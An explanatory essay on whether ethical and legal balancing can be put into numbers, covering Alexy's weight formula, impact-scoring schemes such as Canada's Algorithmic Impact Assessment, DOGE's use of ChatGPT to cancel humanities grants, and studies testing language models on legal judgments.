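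A welfare official could use the formula too. Suppose she grades unannounced visits as a moderate interference with privacy and catching wrongful claims as moderately important, which gives a stalemate. After a pilot like Amsterdam's, she might doubt that the software helps to find wrongful claims, and halve the reliability on that side. The fraction becomes 2 ÷ (2 × ½), or 2, and the applicants' privacy prevails. The formula is useful here because anyone who reads her working can see which doubt changed the result. But a colleague who trusts the software and grades the visits as a serious interference also gets 2, and the formula can't show which of them has judged the visits correctly.

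The choice of 1, 2 and 4 makes no difference when each side has only one factor, because the side with the higher grade wins on any rising scale. It can decide the case when the formula multiplies several factors. For example, a measure might seriously interfere with a right of low abstract weight, for an aim of moderate importance and moderate abstract weight. On Alexy's scale both sides come to 4, a stalemate. With the same assessments but grades worth 1, 2 and 3, the right would come to 3 and the aim to 4, so the measure could go ahead. If the grades were worth 1, 2 and 6, the right would win by 6 to 4.

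Alexy doubles the value at each step because he believes a right's power to resist should grow faster than the interference does. A scale of 1, 2 and 6 would also fit that belief. A programmer who builds the formula into software has to pick one scale, and in close cases this choice could decide who wins.

### A model of one lawyer's judgments

Zufall, Kimura and Peng (2022), in *Towards a simple mathematical model for the legal concept of balancing*, use the kind of continuous scale that Alexy rules out. They chose the case of people who want personal information about them removed from the internet, where the right to privacy and data protection conflicts with the public's right of access to information.

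Their model has three inputs. The first is how well known the person is, from 0.01 for someone unknown, through 0.5 for the mayor of Paris, to 0.95 for the president of the United States. The second is how public the type of information is, from 0.05 for health data, through 0.75 for professional misconduct, to 0.95 for a major crime. The third is how long ago the events happened. Five values for the person, five for the information and six points in time make 150 combinations. A fully qualified German lawyer used standards from case law to give each combination an outcome between 0 and 1, with low values favouring privacy and high values favouring access.

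The researchers then fitted a curve to the 150 outcomes so that a computer could also handle combinations the lawyer had never considered. In the last step, the public's right of access prevails if the outcome is above a threshold.

The table shows a case in the middle of the first two scales. The values for the curve come from the coefficients that Zufall and colleagues published.

| Age of the events | Lawyer's outcome | Fitted curve |
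|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 8 years | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 0.26 |

By the lawyer's figures, a threshold of 0.4 would protect the person's privacy after three years, because 0.35 is below it. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the same information public. Zufall and colleagues see the adjustable threshold as an advantage, because some legal systems give one of the two rights more weight from the start. But choosing the threshold then means deciding how much privacy people should have, which can't be determined from the data.

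It is also unsafe to change the threshold after the lawyer has done the coding. The lawyer kept every outcome for health data below 0.5 so that even a head of state's medical information would stay private. This protection depends on a threshold of about 0.5. The lawyer's outcome for current health data about someone as famous as the American president is 0.40, so an official who lowered the threshold to 0.3 to allow more openness in mid-range cases would also make that data public.

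The curve adds errors of its own. In tests, its predictions differed from the lawyer's outcomes by an average of about 0.07, which is enough to change the result of a close case. In the mid-range case, it gives 0.38 for current information where the lawyer gave 0.50, so at a threshold of 0.4 the fitting error alone reverses the lawyer's decision.

The curve also rises for roughly the first 11 months before it falls, although the researchers based the model on the principle that the public's interest in information fades with time. It gives 0.41 for the same information after one year and 0.37 after three. With a threshold of 0.4, the person could have a new story removed, would have to tolerate it a year later, and could again have it removed after three years.

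The researchers tested the model on one real judgment. The former managing director of a regional association with more than 35,000 members wanted a search engine to delete results about the association's deficit of nearly a million euros. The German Federal Court of Justice refused his request. The researchers entered 0.6 for how well known he was, 0.82 for the type of information and six years for the information's age. The model gave 0.513, which with a threshold of 0.5 favoured keeping the results accessible, as the court had decided.

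The model's result agreed by a very small margin. The researchers had set the second input at 0.82, above their usual 0.75 for professional misconduct, because the misconduct had affected many people. With 0.75, the same curve gives 0.477 and the director wins, as he also does if the first input is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The news reports had mentioned that he called in sick, which would count as health data, but the model accepts only one value for the type of information.

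The choice of inputs can also determine the outcome of a case. Zufall and colleagues list other criteria that may matter, including whether the person is a child, whether the information is accurate and what risk publication would bring. They leave these out for simplicity, so the model treats a child and an adult the same if the other three values are the same.

They accept that another lawyer might have coded some cases differently, and that the model is no substitute for a legal decision. But they argue that it would treat like cases alike, and that people could see how it reached a result. They also suggest that the coded values could represent a democratically legitimate choice. A city council could debate a table of such values in public and vote on it, and a language model could draft the table, with reasons. The council would then have made the ethical judgments in advance, at least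 for the types of case it had thought of.

### Can rights share a scale?

The formula and the model both put a loss of privacy on the same scale as a public gain. Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* discusses the objection that no such scale exists. The American judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Similarly, there is no obvious unit for comparing the 2.4 million euros a year that Amsterdam hoped to save with an inspector's unannounced visit to someone's home.

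The milder form of the objection is that people can rank interferences with rights but can't measure them. A moderate interference is worse than a light one, but nothing shows that it is exactly twice as bad. The weight formula multiplies and divides, so its result depends on how many times worse one grade is than another. Petersen argues that these ratios can't be derived from constitutional values, and that an arbitrary choice of numbers can therefore determine the result.

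Some sceptics go further and deny that anyone can rank different values against each other. *Proportionality Comparability and Parity* summarises their position as the view that there is no rational way to compare conflicting constitutional principles. If they are right, choosing the numbers more carefully wouldn't help.

Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, two German legal scholars who defend balancing, reply that things can be comparable without having a common unit, so a judge choosing between a right and a public aim only needs to rank them. Alexy adds that judges can put both sides on one scale if they argue from the shared point of view of the constitution. This reply works best when the grades are far apart, as in the tobacco case, where few people would say that a printed warning harms producers as much as smoking harms smokers.

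Alexy's scale works less well when the grades are the same. The philosopher Ruth Chang has used a test for whether two options are equal. If they are, a small improvement to one should make it the better option. If a council can't choose between home visits and letters, and still can't after learning that the visits save 1,000 euros a year more than it had thought, the two options were not exactly equal. A result of 1 on the scale can therefore mean that two options are equally good, or only that three grades are too crude to separate them. The legislature may choose freely in both cases, but in the second it might still have good reasons to prefer one option.

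Sartor takes a more ambitious position in *The Logic of Proportionality*, arguing that people constantly reason with quantities they haven't put into numbers. Someone can see without a ruler that one line is about twice as long as another, and experiments he cites suggest that laboratory animals can estimate how much reward they get per unit of time. He thinks judges use the same ability when they conclude that a law reduces privacy a lot and improves security only a little. These estimates are approximate, but they still have to obey the rules of arithmetic.

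In his account, the judge first estimates how far a measure advances or sets back each value, as a share of the most that anyone could reasonably achieve. The judge then estimates how much good or harm this does, multiplies it by the importance of the value, and adds up the results. A loss usually does more harm when there is less to begin with, so a fall in privacy from 5/10 to 4/10 is worse than a fall from 9/10 to 8/10. By this reasoning, an unannounced home visit could do more harm to an applicant who has already handed over her bank records than to one who has disclosed nothing.

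Sartor also addresses alternatives that are much gentler but slightly less effective, which the textbook test of necessity leaves out. He describes a stricter form of balancing in which a measure fails if some alternative would be better for the right and also better overall. Home visits could fail this test if letters would catch slightly fewer wrongful claims but protect far more privacy. He warns that a reviewer could then condemn almost any policy by imagining a better one, so he would let reviewers step in only if the choice was an unreasonable mistake on the evidence available when it was made.

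The comparison with line lengths is imperfect because a ruler can check a guess about length, but nothing similar can check a judge's sense that preventing fraud outweighs privacy. Sartor accepts that people differ more in how much they value a result than in how far they think a measure achieves it, but he believes rough agreement on the importance of values is often enough. His argument is a good defence of judges because it explains how they can balance values rationally without a common unit. It is less useful to a programmer because the quantities exist only in people's heads, so software would have to get them by asking people, as Zufall and colleagues did with their lawyer.

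Other scholars have tried to avoid the problem by comparing percentages. Petersen describes a proposal by Christoph Engel, which divides a measure's benefit by the largest possible benefit, and its harm to a right by the largest possible harm. A fraud check that prevented 20% of wrongful payments and took away 10% of applicants' privacy would pass, because the first percentage is larger. Petersen objects that this treats the two values as equally important, when people often disagree about whether they are. He also thinks it is impossible to say that a measure has restricted a freedom by 30%, 40% or 50%.

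Judges can sometimes decide a case without comparing such different things. The German state of Hesse required publishers to give its libraries a free copy of every publication, and a publisher of expensive art books with small print runs objected. The Constitutional Court accepted the aim but held that the state had to compensate publishers who bore such a heavy burden. A city could likewise compensate applicants whose payments it delayed by mistake, but it would still have to decide whether the home visits were justified.

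Critics of balancing often conclude that elected politicians should make these comparisons, because voters can vote them out. Petersen finds this somewhat plausible, but points out that the political process tends to neglect minorities and can favour powerful lobbies. People who apply for welfare have little political power, which is a reason to let courts review a city council's decisions about them.

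### Civilian harm and military advantage

In the law of armed conflict, the expected harm to civilians is often estimated as a number. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacks if this harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander has to judge this before the attack. The law assesses that judgment by the harm the commander could expect from the information available, even if the actual harm turns out larger or smaller.

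Software can help estimate the civilian harm from an attack. If it has data on the weapon, the building, the time of day and the people likely to be inside, it can model the blast and forecast how many civilians will die. The forecast may be badly wrong, especially about who is in the building. But even a perfect forecast of six deaths wouldn't settle whether six is excessive. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and the advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal the day before an offensive and hardly at all a week later.

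Armed forces have used numerical thresholds to decide who must approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. The threshold didn't determine whether a strike was lawful. A computer could apply a rule like this reliably, because it only has to refer the case to someone more senior.

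In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It suggested using the values of a "reasonable military commander". This standard doesn't give programmers a number to use, and reasonable commanders may disagree in close cases.

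Official positions hold people responsible for judging proportionality, but differ on how closely those people must control each attack. In 2019, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual also treats proportionality as a duty of people, not weapons. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that standard doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

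In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and on those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted human supervision and limits on where, when and for how long they operate. These limits matter because a commander may launch a weapon an hour before it selects its target. She has to judge in advance who will be near the target and how much its destruction will still be worth, and the longer the weapon operates, the more likely one of those judgments will be out of date.

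## Can public impact be scored?

Lawyers have no agreed unit for comparing civilian deaths with the destruction of a bridge. In everyday policymaking, economists often avoid this problem by expressing unlike effects in money. A cost-benefit analysis estimates a policy's value to everyone who gains and its cost to everyone who loses, then subtracts the losses from the gains. Canada's federal government uses points instead to assess automated systems. Departments answer a questionnaire about each system, and the score determines which safeguards it needs.

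### Distributional weights

A plain cost-benefit analysis counts a pound the same whoever receives it. But £1,000 matters more to a family that struggles to pay its rent than to a rich one, and economists can allow for this with distributional weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising policies and projects, uses this formula:

weight = (median income of the population ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

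Analysts first adjust incomes for household size, because a single person lives better than a family of four on the same money. A group at the national median has a weight of 1, a group at half the median has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and a group at twice the median has a weight of about 0.41.

Suppose a policy gives £100 to a household on half the median income and leaves a household on the median income £150 worse off. The same gains and losses produce a net cost of £50 without weights, but a net benefit of £96 when weights make the poorer household's gain count as £246.

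The exponent sets how quickly a pound loses value as people get richer. When income doubles, a pound's value halves if the exponent is 1.0 and falls by about 59% if it is 1.3.

| Exponent | Value of the £100 gain | Result after the £150 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | £100 | −£50 |
| 1.0 | £200 | +£50 |
| 1.3 | £246 | +£96 |
| 1.5 | £283 | +£133 |

This policy passes at any exponent above about 0.58, so analysts could disagree a lot about the exponent and still recommend it. If the median household lost £220 instead, the policy would fail by £20 with an exponent of 1.0 and pass by £26 with 1.3.

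Both of those exponents have official backing. HM Treasury takes 1.3 from a review of international evidence, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting (the method for comparing present and future costs) lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for nearly the same quantity and assumes 1.0.

Better evidence on how much extra money improves people's lives at different incomes could narrow this range, but governments would still face an ethical choice. An estimate of how much people benefit only becomes a weight once a government has decided to add up everyone's benefit and count each person equally. A government that thought it owed most to its poorest citizens could reasonably choose a higher exponent than the evidence suggested. One that preferred to treat every pound alike and leave redistribution to the tax system could choose zero.

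HM Treasury requires analysts to show the weighted figure beside the unweighted one, and bars them from rejecting a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold. A proposal whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs may still be worthwhile if it has large benefits that nobody could price. Decision-makers are responsible for balancing the figures and the unpriced benefits.

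The weights also miss individual circumstances. They depend on the median income of a group, so a poor household in a well-off group gets the same weight as everyone else in it. They don't reflect whether a welfare applicant is seriously ill when the inspector visits.

Analysts can't weight a harm until they have priced it, and avoiding an unannounced home visit has no market price. They could ask people what they would pay to avoid one, but HM Treasury warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent. People on welfare also can't afford to offer much, even if they dread the visit. Another method compares the life satisfaction of people in different circumstances, so a city would have to survey applicants who had and hadn't been visited.

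If no price is available, analysts can work backwards to a switching value, the figure at which the answer changes. Suppose home visits bring a city €1 million a year more than they cost, not counting the harm to 500 applicants whom inspectors visit by mistake. The visits are worthwhile only if each mistaken visit does less than €2,000 of harm on average. An official still has to judge whether the harm is below that figure, but people who disagree with her can now dispute a specific amount.

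### Canada's impact score

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment doesn't measure impact in money. Federal departments must complete it for software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems where an officer makes the final decision. A federal version of Smart Check would therefore need an assessment even if the department called the system advisory.

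The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, grouped into six areas, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce that risk.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the department must describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why it wants to automate, and whether it serves disadvantaged groups |
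| System | 9 | 17 | What the software can do, who developed it and who is accountable for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The decision that the software makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, dignity, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether it uses personal information, and how sensitive the data are |

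These answers produce a raw impact score of up to 169. The other 41 questions produce a mitigation score of up to 77, with 10 points for consulting people and 67 for measures such as data checks, audit trails, appeals and privacy protection. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off its raw score. Otherwise, it gets no reduction. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is in.

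The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets safeguards for each level. The table gives some of the main ones from the 2024 text. The government amended the directive in June 2025. According to the Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes include better testing and monitoring and stronger accountability for senior officials.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
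|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

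Departments could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting the experts. At the higher levels, they also had to train staff more thoroughly and give each person who was refused a benefit an explanation of their own case.

Small differences in scoring can change which requirements apply to a system. Suppose a system has a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. If the department earns 61 mitigation points, or 79% of those available, the score is not reduced. If it earns 62, or just over 80%, the score falls to about 81 and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2024 rules, that one point would have removed the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

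Any set of cut-offs produces borderline cases like this. A more serious weakness comes from adding the areas together. A system that scored the maximum on every question about the decision and its impact, and nothing elsewhere, would get 60 points, or 36%, which would put it in Level II. The example is extreme, because software with such grave effects would probably score points for its data as well, but it shows how low scores in some areas can offset a very high score in another. In the Dutch human rights assessment, by contrast, an algorithm can fail on discrimination however well it does on the right to a legal remedy.

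The rule for missing information is also hard to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, but for the risk questions it treats an unknown risk as a low one. A department that has never checked how its system affects disabled people could therefore get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

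Departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before they use the system, and then publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage Employment Insurance work show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 on an older version of the questionnaire. These scores put the tool in Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or notify claimants. The document also includes the department's written answers, which outsiders can use to question the score.

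There seems to be no published evaluation of how accurately or consistently departments answer. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that people implementing it had looked for a standard to meet but that nobody had developed one. Without a shared standard, two departments could describe similar systems differently and end up with different safeguards. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the questions and scoring method have also changed over the years, so comparing an old score with a new one is risky.

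The score still has a practical advantage over an informal review. Once a system reaches Level II, a manager in a hurry can't decide that expert review is unnecessary. But the people who wrote the questionnaire had to decide how many points each harm deserved, and a department that fills it in accepts their choices.

### The EU's written assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, rather than calculate a score, before they use a high-risk AI system. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists these organisations as public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to assess insurance risks. The duty will start later than the August 2026 date given in the report.

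A city covered by the article would have to describe how it planned to use the system, for how long and how often. It would have to identify the people likely to be affected and the harm they might suffer. It would also have to explain how staff would supervise the system and what the city would do if the harm occurred, including how people could complain.

This format suits ethical judgement better in one respect, because a serious risk to one group can't be obscured by a total score. If a city wrote that mistaken investigations would fall mainly on single mothers, a reader could ask why it thought that acceptable. A Canadian department may give the same information in its written answers, but the safeguards depend on its score.

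An organisation could also play down the risks in a fluent written account. CECU describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. An answer that indicates a serious risk doesn't automatically bring in two outside experts, though in Canada it might. Both methods depend on the organisation being honest about its system. A public body could use them together, with a score to trigger closer scrutiny and a written account to justify the decision.

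### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A language model appears to make public impact easier to assess, since an official can ask for a verdict in a sentence and repeat the question for a thousand cases. The US government tried something similar in 2025, when it reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums and other cultural work. That April, it cancelled the grants of more than 1,400 writers, scholars, researchers and organisations, according to the Authors Guild (2026), which represented some of the people who sued.

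Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used ChatGPT to help sort the grants. The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists the court exhibits, which include a spreadsheet that Justin Fox of DOGE compiled. He gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He told the model to answer "factually" in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, then a brief explanation.

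Fox also made a "Detection List" of keywords such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", which he used to find what he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

The prompt asked whether a grant related to DEI, not what it was worth to the public. A history of a tribal court might be excellent scholarship or a waste of money, and "yes" would be a plausible answer in either case. The words "relate at all" are also so broad that a passing mention of equality might be enough. Asking for a factual answer couldn't fix this, because the prompt gave no definition of DEI to check the facts against. An answer of 120 characters has room for about 20 words, too few to set out a project's benefits and compare them with its cost.

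This also makes an error rate hard to calculate. A reviewer could count the grants that ChatGPT had misclassified only after choosing a definition of DEI, and a different definition would give a different count. Even a perfect classification would not have settled whether the government should cancel the grants identified as DEI.

In the American Historical Association's *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the government had cancelled grants because of the viewpoints they expressed, that DOGE had no legal authority to do so, and that many of the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The brief discussed grants from the Biden years separately, so the DEI label was not the only ground in dispute.

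On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the mass cancellation was unconstitutional. She found that DOGE staff had effectively controlled the decisions and overridden recommendations from the endowment's leaders, as Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process* recounts. Congress had never given DOGE the power to choose which grants to end.

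Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) adds that McMahon pointed out how little Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh understood about the grants. Both came from the technology industry and lacked government experience. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay out the money immediately.

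The judge also called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" and held that using it "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct nor gives the Government carte blanche", in a passage quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants Terminated*.

A more careful official could have asked ChatGPT who would use the results of each project, what evidence supported the expected benefits and what would be lost if the funding stopped. She could also have given it the full application and the expert reviews, and asked for the strongest reasons to keep the grant. The endowment's leaders would then have had a more useful file, but they would still have had to decide whether a museum exhibition or a dictionary of a dying language was worth more than the money saved.

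## How well do language models make these judgments?

A language model will usually give an official a fluent answer about a grant or a welfare case. Judging whether the answer is good is harder, because most ethical questions have no agreed answer to check it against. Some researchers therefore compare models' answers with those of courts or ordinary people. Others change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the model's answer changes.

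### Free-speech cases

The case law of the European Court of Human Rights is the closest thing to an answer key for proportionality. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) used it to test OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They collected 30 recent cases in which someone claimed that a state had violated their freedom of expression, and reported results for 22.

For each case, GPT-5.4 received the facts and the national law as the Court had summarised them, about 5,000 words on average, and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. It had to predict the outcome and write an assessment. In such cases, the Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last step includes the balancing.

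The researchers tried three prompts. In the first, they gave the model the facts and asked for a reasoned decision. In the second, they added a legal expert's description of the four steps. In the third, they supplied the Court's own guide to its free-speech case law and told the model to work out a method from it before deciding the case.

Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments with the Court's reasoning. They scored each step from 1 to 5 for how fully it covered what the Court had considered, or 0 if the step was missing.

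| Prompt | Correct predictions out of 22 | Students' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 18 (82%) | 3.95 |
| Expert's four steps | 17 (77%) | 4.45 |
| Court's guide | 17 (77%) | 4.22 |
| No model, always answer "violation" | 17 (77%) | – |

An accuracy of around 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because the Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases. Predicting a violation every time (last row) would have done as well as GPT-5.4 did with two of the three prompts. The state won only five cases, which is too few to show whether the model can recognise a justified restriction, and Raina and colleagues list a bias towards predicting violations among its recurring faults.

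The quality of the reasoning did not indicate whether the prediction was correct either. Assessments that led to a correct prediction scored 4.27 on average, and those that led to a wrong one scored 4.20. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.08. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which would make a real link hard to detect in a sample this small. Still, these results give an official no evidence that a thorough memo from the model is more likely to match the Court's conclusion.

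GPT-5.4 went through all four steps of the test in most cases, even when the prompt did not describe them. But it skipped the question of lawfulness in about 10% of the facts-only answers. The students found its treatment of necessity the weakest part under all three prompts.

One of the cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that prisons could treat these differently from published books, because someone could hide messages in a thick stack and staff couldn't reasonably be expected to check every page. The students saw two of the model's answers, and both scored only 2 for necessity because they missed this practical point. Raina and colleagues suggest that the Court was drawing on an unspoken understanding of what it takes to run a prison. A welfare office has similar knowledge. Whether letters could replace home visits depends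 partly on how many hours staff would spend chasing replies, and a model can't account for that unless the file mentions it.

GPT-5.4 also had difficulty assessing lawfulness in the same case. With the expert's prompt, it wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the restriction was unlawful. That finding would have been enough to establish a violation, but the model went on to the next step without concluding that there was one. Its analysis gave weight to a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court later overturned. The Court treated the restriction as lawful because neither side disputed its lawfulness, but GPT-5.4 had not been given that information.

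The researchers also asked three newer models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, to mark the same assessments. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. Each model's marks correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a marking pattern of their own and can't replace human graders.

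That conclusion is sensible, but the figures don't prove that the students marked better. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly every answer scored 4 or 5. Their average therefore barely separated good answers from bad ones, and any grader would have found it hard to track.

The study covers one right and one model, and the raters were students supervised by an expert. About half the judgments may have appeared before the model's training data ended in August 2025, so the model could have seen some of the answers. It also had the advantage of working from facts the Court had already sorted after hearing both sides, whereas a welfare official's file would be messier.

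### What counts as reasonable

Courts often ask whether someone behaved reasonably, and the law deliberately leaves "reasonable" vague. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 language models 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, or how long a typical traffic stop should last. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times, with only a number.

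The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, were six versions of Claude (3.5 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5), five of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, five of Llama 3.1 to 4, five of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, three of DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two of Grok 3.

Patel and colleagues reported that the models' typical answers were generally close to people's. They also reported that no average was wildly different, but some of their own figures seem inconsistent with this.

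| Reasonable amount (median answer) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

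In each row, the models gave answers more favorable to the government or to companies than people did. The researchers are cautious about this pattern because they had not designed the questions to detect it. One possible explanation is that the models were repeating existing rules. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. Nearly every model gave 24 hours as the right notice for a landlord, which is a common period in American tenancy law. If this explanation is right, an official who asks a model what is reasonable may get an answer that reflects usual practice, which is little help in judging whether that practice is too harsh.

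On most questions, answers also varied much less from model to model than from person to person. Nearly all the models gave $50 as the fee a city should charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, while people's answers varied widely. On immigrant detention, however, the models' answers varied more than people's.

Uniform answers appeal to a city that wants to treat like cases alike, but they also mean that everyone gets the same mistake. If one welfare officer thinks three days is a reasonable deadline for sending in bank statements, her view affects only the applicants she handles. If every officer consults a model that gives the same answer, it affects all applicants. Using 12 copies of the model probably wouldn't add the dissenting view that a jury of 12 people might include.

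The models' answers were slightly closer to those of men than women, white people than others, people over 45 than younger people, and graduates than non-graduates. For example, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with non-graduates.

### Details that should not matter

Researchers can compare criminal sentences as numbers, and the law specifies which facts may affect them. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, wealth or sexual orientation, the judge's age, or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. They left out offences where a detail could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Then they asked 16 models for the sentence.

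At the setting that keeps random variation lowest, a change of this kind altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of these differences are random, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers checked whether each detail consistently raised or lowered sentences. If they counted every result with less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, a model that ignored all 96 details they analysed would still appear biased on about ten. Of the 15 models in this part of the test, 14 showed more effects than chance could plausibly explain.

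When the defendant's sex affected sentencing, the models generally gave women shorter sentences. When household registration did, they tended to give longer sentences to people registered as rural. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. The bias tests show that an effect is consistent, but it may not add many months to a sentence.

The models' sentences were also inaccurate, missing the real ones by an average of 65 months. The average error was more than twice the length of the real sentence. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so larger ones might do better. But the sample included a DeepSeek reasoning model that was not clearly fairer than the rest, and Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were less biased.

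An earlier experiment produced a result more favorable to language models. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The versions varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and changing the prompt did not make it behave like the judges.

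The two results can both be true. An appeal has only two outcomes, so an influence shows up only if it is strong enough to change who wins, while a sentence measured in months can show a small influence. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o or the judges did better. A lawyer who thinks judges should apply precedent regardless of who the defendant is would say GPT-4o did, while one who thinks mercy belongs in judging would prefer the humans.

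### When the better advocate wins

A fair decision-maker listens to both sides, but this creates another risk, that the better speaker will win regardless of the merits of the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where models fall between being unmoved by any argument and always siding with the better speaker.

They chose 15 appeals on which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The judges were 20 set-ups of models from six developers:

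- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5
- Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 Flash-Lite
- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano
- DeepSeek 3.1
- Qwen3 in two sizes
- Mistral Small and its reasoning version, Magistral

Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so over many trials the merits of the cases should favor each advocate equally often. If the judges decided only on the merits, each advocate would win half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 90% of the time.

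Some of this may be harmless, because a stronger advocate may find a better legal point. The researchers tested this by setting advocates against themselves and giving one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, so legal content does seem to affect who wins, but the effect was small. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did, so the models were responding to something that the graduates didn't find important.

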